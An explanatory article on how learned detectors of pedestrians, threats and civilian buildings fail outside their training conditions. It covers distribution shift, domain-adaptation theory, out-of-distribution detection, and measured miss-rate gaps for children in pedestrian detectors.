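# Failure of learned classifiers for people, threats and civilian objects outside their training conditions

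## What a learned classifier of people, threats and civilian objects does

A learned classifier is a function that turns sensor input into a score for a category. A computer fits the function to labelled examples instead of engineers writing its rules by hand. Cars use such classifiers to find pedestrians, and security systems use them to find guns in camera footage. A detector is a classifier that also locates the object in the image. A car with a built-in instruction never to hit a person can follow it only by using its person detector, so the instruction has no effect when the detector finds nobody.

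The same dependence holds for any protected category, meaning a class given special care by a rule or a designer, such as children, civilians, hospitals or aid workers. Some are harder to detect than others. For example, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, but "civilian" is a legal status with no fixed appearance.

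### From sensor to action

A classifier's input comes from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), which produces an array of numbers. People then label a large sample of these arrays. One well-known sample for driving is nuScenes, a collection of street recordings that *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) reviews. The nuScenes labels are mostly boxes around the objects near the car, each with a class from a fixed list.

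People choose the list of classes, and a classifier can only output what is on it. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, converts the annotators' detailed classes into a shorter list for detectors. Adults become "pedestrian", bendy and rigid buses both become "bus", and ambulances become "void", which is not on the list. This is reasonable for a traffic benchmark, but a detector with this list has no output for ambulances, which the law of war protects, however accurate it is on other classes.

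During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal parameters so as to reduce the average loss over n examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the label that a person gave it, f is the classifier, and the loss measures how far the output is from the label. The formula compares outputs only with labels, not with the people themselves. It is also an average, so errors on rare groups can have little effect on it. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes for adult pedestrians and 2,066 for children, about a hundred to one. On a test set with that mix, a detector that found every adult and missed every child would miss just under 1 per cent of pedestrians.

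The network computes intermediate quantities, called features, between its input and output. Nobody specifies these features in advance. In image networks, early features respond to edges and curves, and later ones combine these into whatever patterns separate the labelled classes. The network therefore uses a proxy, a measurable pattern, in place of the category itself.

The classifier produces a score from the features. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) describes the common probabilistic form, in which the classifier estimates the probability of each class given the features and outputs the most probable class. The paper also explains that no classifier can be right every time, because two instances with identical features may belong to different classes. For example, a fighter out of uniform and a civilian in the same clothes can have identical features in images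 from any camera.

A safety system usually acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the score is the true probability p that a person is present, missing a person does harm M, and an unneeded stop does harm F. Braking is then worthwhile when p·M exceeds (1 − p)·F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). A designer who counts a missed person as 99 times worse than an unneeded stop should therefore set the threshold at 0.01. This calculation holds only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If people seen from an unfamiliar angle score 0.001, the car will not brake for them even with this low threshold.

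The miss rate is the share of real members of a category that the classifier fails to report, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-members that it reports as members. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and it falls when the category is rare, even if the other two rates stay the same. Lowering the threshold for reporting a member reduces misses but adds false alarms. To find faces to blur in its street images, *nuScenes* set the threshold for extremely high recall (one minus the miss rate), then raised precision by deleting reports that did not overlap with known objects such as pedestrians. The second step was possible because human annotators had already marked the pedestrians, whereas a car in traffic has no such annotations to check against.

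Who an error harms depends on what the classifier detects. A car's person detector endangers someone in the road when it misses them. When it reports a person who is not there, the car brakes unnecessarily, which puts its passengers and the driver behind at risk. If a threat detector misses a threat, the people it is meant to protect are exposed, while a false alarm can lead a guard, a police unit or a weapon to target someone holding an umbrella. Setting a low detection threshold to be safe is therefore sensible for a person detector but may be deadly for a threat detector. A single accuracy figure counts all these errors equally.

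### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the sensor input and y its label. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), and a distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and that of the data the classifier is used on. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three kinds of shift by which part of the distribution changes.

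In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the probability of each label given an input, stays the same. For example, a detector trained on pictures taken from street height and then mounted on a drone receives images of heads and shoulders from above, though a human annotator would still label each one "person". Dive into Deep Learning gives a related anecdote, without names or figures, about a face detector that did well on all benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set contained none. Engineers can detect covariate shift without new labels by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed.

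Label shift is a change in p(y), the frequency of each category, while p(x | y), the way members of each category look, stays the same. For example, a gun detector may be trained on a set of images in which half contain a gun, then used in school corridors, where guns are very rare. Guns look the same in both settings, so the miss rate and false alarm rate need not change, but a much larger share of the alarms will be false. *Distribution shift*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, calls this setting anti-causal because the classifier infers a cause, the gun, from its effect, the pixels.

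Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). If a school opens in a former barracks, the roof and yard may look exactly the same from above, but the correct label has changed from military to civilian. Dive into Deep Learning describes the limiting case with cats and dogs: if the inputs keep the same distribution and every label flips, no method that has only the inputs can distinguish this from no change. Monitoring the camera feed will not help in such a case, so someone who knows that children now use the building has to supply new labels.

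### Two gaps between category, label and score

These definitions assume that the label matches the category, which is a large assumption for "threat" or "civilian". A machine treats someone correctly only if three things agree: the category (whether he poses a threat), the label an annotator would give him under the labelling instructions (whether he carries a rifle), and the classifier's score.

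A recognition gap is a mismatch between the classifier's score and the label. The label fits the category well, but the classifier no longer finds the pattern it was trained to find. For example, any annotator would label a pedestrian bending down to tie a shoe as "person", but the classifier might give that label a score of 0.03. Covariate shift is usually the suspected cause.

A validity gap is a mismatch between the label a classifier learns and the category its designers want to detect. The classifier's score may follow the label accurately even when the label is a poor sign of the category. If designers want to detect threats and annotators label people with rifles, a classifier can find every rifle and still report hunters, farmers and night watchmen as threats. A rifle may have been a fair sign of a threat in one district until the fighting stopped, but it never was in a district where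 most households own one. Measurement researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure represents the concept it is meant to measure.

The usual test of a classifier, a held-out test, cannot find a validity gap. Engineers keep back some examples from the same source as the training data and compare the classifier's scores with the labels on those examples. The training and test labels come from the same instructions, so a classifier of rifles passes as a classifier of threats. Collecting more pictures does not help unless somebody changes the instructions. For a recognition gap, however, more pictures from the new place are the obvious thing to try.

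Shortcuts share features with both gaps. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described one from his laboratory. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one box at a time and so one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a picture of which pixels influence the score, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the specimens. The labels were correct, but the bubbles were linked to species only in those photographs, so the cause resembles a validity gap. As with a recognition gap, fresh photographs with correct labels would expose the error, though held-out pictures from the same boxes would not.

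### The legend of the tank detector

Teachers usually illustrate shortcuts with a different story. In the common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees and got perfect results, but someone later noticed that it had learned to recognize the weather, because the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* presents a variant as fact, with morning and noon shadows in place of clouds, and the AI Incident Database lists the story as Incident 29, under *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011).

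The tank story probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the army, the make of the tanks (plywood in some versions) and whether the network had detected the weather, the time of day or differences in how the film was developed. None leads back to an original report. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, philosophical critics of AI, told the story in a 1992 article that used the word "legend". *Detecting Tanks*, by jefftk, points out that the article gives no source and that Hubert Dreyfus reused the passage almost unchanged in a book that year. The book version omits the word "legend".

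The story resembles a real project from 1962 and 1963, in which Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 project report also described a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images, which would have prevented the system from relying on brightness as the network in the story does. *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. He recalled remarking at a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, and that the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He mentioned no test of the idea. Gwern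 suggests that the talk concerned Kanal's project and that later tellers presented Fredkin's suggestion as fact, which is plausible, though nobody has documented it.

Gwern also argues that modern networks seldom fail this way, because their training sets are large and varied and engineers deliberately alter the brightness of training images. This argument is persuasive for overall brightness, but only measurement can show how much subtler regularities, such as the usual posture or clothing of the people in a dataset, affect a detector.

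### How to attribute a failure

When a machine hits the wrong thing, "the AI failed" can refer to several different events. The input may have been unlike the training data, which an investigator can determine only with some knowledge of that data. The label may have been a poor stand-in for the category, and the evidence for that is in the labelling instructions. Or stale data or a human step may have caused the harm instead, since a classifier can be right about an old photograph and an operator can ignore a correct report. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, from Tech Policy Press, makes a similar distinction between flawed inputs, for which no algorithm can compensate, and the limits of the models themselves. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations disarmament institute, lists what field data must be for an autonomous system to perform as intended: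 complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data used in its development and testing. An outdated record is inaccurate by this standard, while an image from an unusual camera angle is not aligned with the earlier data.

When a weapons system fails, a learned classifier may not have been involved. Cummings (2026) writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems still consists of rules written by people, although efforts to add neural networks are under way. She also notes that militaries do not readily share performance problems, so in many military cases outsiders will not learn whether a classifier was involved.

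Where many labelled cases exist from both the old and the new setting, statistics can do part of the work. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the example of a model with training data from West Virginia and users in Maryland. Write P for the old setting and Q for the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the expected loss at input x in each. The method brings in a shared distribution of inputs, S, and splits the rise in loss into three parts:

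E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The outer two brackets measure the effect of changed inputs. The middle one compares both settings on the same inputs, so any difference there comes from a changed relation between input and label. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach to search for subgroups with an especially large decline, which an average over adults and children can hide.

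These tools have limits that matter for cameras. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) develops a similar method, which assumes that the inputs of the two settings overlap and works on images only through simplified summaries of their content. All such methods take the labels as given, so they cannot detect a validity gap. Nor can anyone estimate a distribution from a single crash or strike.

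Investigators of a single case have to rely on records and witnesses, as with the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the preliminary findings of a US military investigation were that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths.

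According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, walls separated the school from the military area by around 2017, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Images showed the change, unlike in the limiting case of concept shift, where nothing visible changes, but the people choosing targets did not have this evidence in front of them.

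Targeting staff used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs, and officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence ties its software to the strike. Both news reports rest on preliminary findings or on officials' descriptions of an internal inquiry, so details may change. On the current evidence, Minab is a case of stale data and human error, in which nobody corrected an old database entry and staff relied on the system to catch it. Neither report describes a learned classifier giving the building a wrong score.

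## What learning theory says about new conditions

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a classifier fitted to some examples will also be accurate on others. Its standard guarantees assume that both sets of examples come from the same distribution. A detector that moves from one city to another, or from a street camera to a drone, loses these guarantees unless a further assumption connects the two settings. Researchers call the problem of training in one setting for use in another "domain adaptation".

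### Why some assumption is always necessary

Suppose an engineer has labelled images from an old setting but only unlabelled images from a new one. As in the limiting case of concept shift, the engineer cannot tell from these data whether a given set of labels for the new images is all correct or all reversed. Any training method therefore returns the same classifier in both cases, and that classifier is right about each new image in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

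Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into theorems. For any training method and any number of examples, they constructed a case in which the method has at least an even chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time.

The theorems hold even under covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs change but each input keeps its label, as a person is still a person in every city. A simple example from the paper shows why. Points lie at small equal steps along a line. The old data are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No input has changed its label, because no input occurs in both settings. But a rule that classifies points by whether they fall above or below a cut-off, trained on the old data, is wrong about almost all of the new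 data. The same problem arises with photographs, because a camera almost never records exactly the same array of pixels twice. Assuming that identical images keep their labels therefore tells us little about the labels of images that are merely similar.

A popular remedy is to give more weight during training to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labelled old data and the same unlabelled new data. Re-weighting cuts the error in the new setting from 100 per cent to almost zero in one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100 per cent in the other, where the new labels are reversed. An engineer cannot tell from the data which task is the real one.

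Stronger assumptions help, but Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong ones, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found that most of these examples can be unlabelled images from the new setting, which are easy to collect.

The cases in these proofs are contrived. Pedestrians in a new city are unlikely to look like the lamp posts in the old one, though a reversed label is more plausible for buildings, such as a barracks that has become a school. The theorems show that any accuracy claim about an untested place depends on an assumption about that place, and that unlabelled images cannot confirm the assumption.

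### A bound on the error in a new setting

Two assumptions are enough when they hold together: the inputs in the two settings are similar, and some single classifier does well in both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, express this as an upper limit on the error in the new setting:

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + ½·d + λ

The limit applies to every classifier h in a chosen family, such as all networks with a given architecture. The term e_old(h) is the classifier's error in the old setting, which a held-out test estimates.

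The term d is a distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The definition doesn't use labels, so engineers can estimate d with the same kind of classifier that detects covariate shift by telling old images from new ones. Half of d is roughly 1 minus the sum of that classifier's two error rates. If it mistakes 10 per cent of the old images for new and 10 per cent of the new for old, ½·d is about 0.8, and the limit is already too high to be of much use. A classifier that had to tell street-level photographs from drone photographs would probably make far fewer mistakes, which would make ½·d even larger. When engineers use estimates instead of exact values, the full theorem adds a margin that shrinks as the samples grow and widens with the complexity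 of the family.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the family reaches on the two settings, its old error plus its new error. Call that classifier h*. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so e_new(h) is at most e_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of d, that rate of disagreement exceeds the rate in the old setting by at most ½·d.
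3. In the old setting the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most e_old(h) + e_old(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

Calculating λ requires labelled examples from the new setting, because one of the two error rates it adds together is measured against the new labels. The paper treats a small λ as the relevant case for adaptation. That is reasonable for people seen from a new angle, since human annotators recognise people from both angles. But λ depends on the best classifier in one particular family, and for a category such as "threat", where the visible signs differ from one district to the next, that family may contain no classifier that does well in both places.

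Later work still has this difficulty, but in a different term of the bound. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version that replaces λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how badly the correct labelling rule for one setting does in the other. This error also depends on the new labels.

A different approach is to train a network so that its features look the same in both settings, which makes d small. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which the features match and the error is low in the old setting, but the classifier still fails in the new one. For instance, a network could make the two sets of features match by giving people in the new setting the features that lamp posts had in the old one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that reducing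 the distance can be insufficient when no classifier in the family has a low error on both samples.

### Shortcuts and a toy example

Even when λ is small, training may not return the classifier that does well in both settings. Any pattern that predicts the old labels reduces the training loss, whether or not it belongs to the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. The bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs were such a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that psychologists, teachers and linguists know of related problems, so shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including living ones. According to a literature summary in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easier features instead of those that make up the object, so they can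 label the same object differently in different surroundings.

In a toy example of this process, with invented numbers, half of the images contain a person, and a detector can use two yes-or-no cues that make their mistakes independently. Cue A, the outline of a body, is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere. Cue B, whether something upright stands on a pavement, is right 98 per cent of the time in the training city. In a new town, where people walk in the road and traders stack goods on the pavement, cue B is right only 40 per cent of the time.

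Training selects B, which is the correct choice on the training data. The cues disagree on 11.6 per cent of the training images. Only B is right on 9.8 per cent of all images, and only A is right on 1.8 per cent. Even a detector that weighs both cues perfectly will therefore follow B whenever they differ, which is the same as ignoring A. A held-out test of 1,000 images from the same city confirms the choice, with about 980 correct answers for B and about 900 for A, but in the new town the detector is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

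Suppose the family contains only two rules, "follow A" and "follow B". The cues disagree on 11.6 per cent of images in training and 58 per cent in the new town, so ½·d is 0.464. Following A gives an error of 10 per cent in both settings, while following B gives 2 per cent in training and 60 per cent in the new town. A has the lower combined error, so λ is 0.20. The bound is then as follows.

| Rule | Error in the old city | Upper limit for the new town | Actual error in the new town |
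|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 10% | 76.4% | 10% |
| Follow B | 2% | 68.4% | 60% |

Both limits are correct, but B, the rule that fails, has the lower one. The bound adds the same ½·d and λ to the old-setting error of every classifier in a family, so a classifier with a lower error in the old setting always gets a lower limit.

The jump in disagreement from 11.6 to 58 per cent is visible without labels and is good evidence that something has changed, but it does not show which cue has failed. If A were right 40 per cent of the time in the new town and B 90 per cent, the cues would also disagree on 58 per cent of images, and every combination of cues would be exactly as common as before. The detector that follows B would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. An annotator can tell the two cases apart by labelling a few images. In the town as first described, A is right on about 93 per cent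 of the images where the cues disagree, so an annotator who looked at twenty of those would almost certainly notice that B had failed.

Researchers have built real datasets with the same structure. In ColoredMNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, colour goes with the label in some groups of images and against it in others. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate on the +90% and +80% groups, where the link between colour and label is strongly positive, but poor on the −90% group, where it is reversed. Adding another group with a positive link to the data left a large gap between the worst group and the typical one. Adding a group with a reversed link, in which the colour shortcut gives the wrong answer, closed most of that gap.

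If the training data already contain exceptions to the usual pattern, engineers can try to find them and give them more weight. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, does this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The network classifies typical pictures by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so a small fixed disturbance of the input changes its classification of the exceptions far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the pictures identified by this test raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the true groups were known in advance. The method only works if the dataset contains exceptions. If every pedestrian in a dataset walks upright, no method of this kind can reveal that the detector relies on posture.

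When there are very few exceptions, researchers can choose the wrong corrected model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that scores on validation data, the examples used to choose between models, were well above the scores on the final test. In one version of a hair-colour task, the model chosen on the validation data also generalised worse than one available with a different setting of the method. The study notes that when a minority group has only two examples, a model may classify both correctly by chance and be selected.

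General-purpose methods for training classifiers to handle unfamiliar settings have a modest record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews later benchmarks and notes that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still have large performance gaps on natural ones, such as those in satellite images.

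### Underspecification

In the toy example, the wrong rule scores higher on the held-out test. The two rules can also score the same. Suppose B is right 90 per cent of the time in the training city instead of 98. Detectors that follow A and detectors that follow B then get the same score, and chance may decide which kind training produces, for example through the random numbers that set the network's starting values. In the new town, a detector that follows A will be right 90 per cent of the time and one that follows B 40 per cent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the held-out test together do not determine which of several very different classifiers the engineer ends up with.

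A medical example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models must detect tumour tissue in these images, and the final test uses a hospital absent from the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of networks on this task with different random starting points. Among models that scored 95 per cent on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strongly altering the training images, a common way to make networks less sensitive to details, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

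For a buyer, this means a certificate for one version of a detector may not apply to the next, even if the supplier trains both on the same data and they get the same held-out score.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system's accuracy in new conditions is uncertain, it could still detect inputs unlike its training data and then slow down or ask a human. Out-of-distribution detection aims to do this by giving each input a familiarity score and rejecting inputs below a threshold. Most of the theory concerns inputs from categories absent in training, such as a wheelchair user shown to a system that has learned only "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

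Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when a method can, in principle, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They count detection as learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable as the familiar training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. This is difficult because the method is trained without any unfamiliar examples. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so that the same image could belong to either group, no method succeeds in general. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that even when the groups are separate, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

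Digital images meet that last condition because they have a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed number of possible values. But there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting unfamiliar images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

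Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They apply a weaker standard, in which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case instead of having a single limit. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive. However, an engineer who does not know which case applies also does not know how many examples are enough.

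*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical criticism of the many methods that treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an object is unfamiliar. That uncertainty is about which known label to choose, so the classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar object that closely matches one of them. Across 14 image networks, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, these methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar. They also reject some familiar images, because a picture with several objects can leave the classifier unsure which one to name.

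Other methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. These fail when training did not require the network to learn the features that distinguish the new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the network gave dogs features similar to those of cats. The method ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes with probability 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing.

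The paper goes through the usual remedies and finds problems with each:

- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than ten percentage points.
- Adding an "anything else" category worked only for objects similar to the examples in that category.
- Methods that represent doubt about the network's own parameters became less useful as the familiar training data grew, because that doubt shrinks with more data.
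- Larger models did better, but even the largest one tested gave some familiar and unfamiliar images features that no method could separate.

A person detector trained to be unsure about odd images may be worse at recognising someone who is crawling or carrying a mattress. Such an image is unusual, but the detector should still recognise the person in it. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to decide whether they want a system to cope with a change or to flag it.

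According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of language models that also reviews work on classifiers, many detection methods fail when an input contains a strong shortcut, because the model stays highly confident in its wrong answer. The toy detector would have the same problem. Every combination of the two cues occurs in the training city, so no single image from the new town is unfamiliar, and the detector remains 98 per cent confident even though it is wrong more often than right.

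Detavernier and De Bock propose measuring how much a classifier's estimated probabilities could change before its answer would change. In their experiments, this measure remained more reliable under distribution shift than the usual uncertainty scores. They worked mainly with naive Bayes classifiers, which are far simpler than image networks, so it is too early to say whether the result holds for classifiers that use camera images.

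### When accuracy in the old setting predicts accuracy in the new one

The theory so far allows almost any relation between a model's accuracy under old and new conditions, but experiments often show an orderly one. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy in a new setting. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points usually lay close to a straight line.

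One of their tests, which is closely related to civilian buildings, has models classify satellite images by the use of the land or building. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Across 162 models, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the new scores. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but seldom off it. A team choosing between two such models can therefore reasonably take the one with the better held-out score.

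A strong correlation is not the same as a small loss, since the line usually lies below the point where old and new accuracy are equal. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, rescales the accuracies. The factor α describes how far apart the categories remain in the new setting, and γ describes how much noisier the inputs become. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95 per cent accuracy in the old setting reaches about 87.5 per cent in the new one, and a model with 99 per cent reaches about 95. If the ratio is 0.5, the first model drops to about 79 per cent. The ratio depends on the new setting, so the held-out test gives no information about it.

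The formula also assumes that the change in the inputs does not depend on the particular model. Miller and colleagues note that the line can stop holding when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. This is normal in war, where fighters choose camouflage and clothing to defeat whatever is being used to find them.

The linear relationship between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy in new ones also fails on some non-military data. Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, shows no clear trend. On animal photographs from automatic cameras, models first trained on a large general image collection followed one line. Models trained only on the animal photographs followed another, and fitted it much less closely. When random noise was added to small photographs, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variation, but this rose to 93 per cent when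 the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. It is therefore hard to predict which changes in conditions will preserve the relationship.

In some conditions, models that are more accurate in the training setting are less accurate in a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined two common faults of real datasets, wrong labels and a misleading cue, in experiments on coloured digits and satellite images. When few labels were wrong, models that did better in the training setting also did better in the new one, but when many were wrong the relation reversed, and the model with the best held-out score tended to be the worst choice for the new setting. On the satellite images, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the network had fitted every wrong label. The reversal is a more serious concern for categories such as "threat", on which annotators are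 likely to disagree, than for "pedestrian".

The relation is also reversed in the toy example, where replacing A with B raises accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent in the old city but lowers it from 90 to 40 per cent in the new town. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are not typical of image datasets, but they do not rule one out for a particular detector.

### The size of the loss in a given place

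None of these results is enough to calculate how much accuracy a particular detector will lose in a particular place. Calculating the bound requires λ, using the straight line requires its slope, and estimating either requires labelled examples from the new setting. Even with λ known, the bound in the toy example allowed an error of 76.4 per cent for a rule whose actual error was 10 per cent. Losses for person detectors therefore have to be measured in experiments, which cover only the places and conditions that somebody has tried.

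Most of the theory also concerns average error, which can hide a loss of accuracy on a small group such as children. It measures that error against the labels, so it does not account for any validity gap between the labels and what they are meant to represent.

The number of labelled examples needed depends on what the engineer wants to know. In the toy example, a hundred images from the new town would be enough to show that the detector fails there, since it would be right on only about 40 of them. Far more would be needed to show that a good detector misses fewer than one person in ten thousand.

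## Dataset experiments on detecting people

Most measurements of person detectors use datasets of street images in which annotators have drawn boxes around pedestrians. Researchers run a trained detector on the images, compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes, and calculate the miss rate for each group of people or each place. The detector stays fixed, so any difference in the miss rate comes from the images or the labels.

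A detection usually counts as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box is more than half of the area they cover together. The same error in pixels reduces this overlap more when the person is small. Suppose the detector's box is the right size but sits 7 pixels too far to one side. The overlap is 79 per cent if the person is 60 pixels wide, but only 48 per cent if the person is 20 pixels wide. The second detection counts as a miss, even though the detector found somebody there.

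The threshold matters even more. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called ALFNet on one set of images at several thresholds. ALFNet missed 7 per cent of the people when every box counted as a detection, 34 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 61 per cent at 0.75. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, the difference between two groups at the same threshold is more informative than either figure alone. These comparisons leave out false alarms, because a box drawn around an object such as a lamp post can't be assigned to an age group or sex.

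### Age, sex and skin tone

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors, four for many kinds of object and four for pedestrians only, on 8,311 images from four test sets. Three of the sets come from European cities (CityPersons, and EuroCity by day and by night) and the fourth, BDD100k, from the United States. Two annotators recorded the apparent sex and age group of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and a third person settled disagreements. Only 591 of the 20,115 age labels were for children. The annotators labelled skin tone only in BDD100k, because the European images contained few dark-skinned people.

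On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of the children and 23.75 per cent of the adults. The abstract gives the miss rate for children as "20.14% higher", which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children about 85 per cent more often. The age gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The average gap was only 1.19 percentage points between the sexes and 0.44 between light and dark skin.

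The averages hide large differences between detectors. The rates below come from one of the study's checks, which used all the children and a random 80 per cent of the adults.

| Detector | Finds | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | many objects | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | many objects | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | many objects | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
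| RetinaNet | many objects | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | pedestrians | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| CSP | pedestrians | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| ALFNet | pedestrians | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| PRNet | pedestrians | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest children, but they have the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates because they missed so few adults. CSP had the most equal miss rates for the two groups, even though it missed half of the children. For a child's safety, the absolute miss rate matters more than the ratio.

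To test whether the small share of children had distorted the result, Li and colleagues cut the adults to 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of their original number and found the gap each time. This check is weaker than it looks, because a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as all the adults, so the gap was very unlikely to disappear. The check also does not add children to the test or to the training data, where a shortage of them could make a detector worse at finding children.

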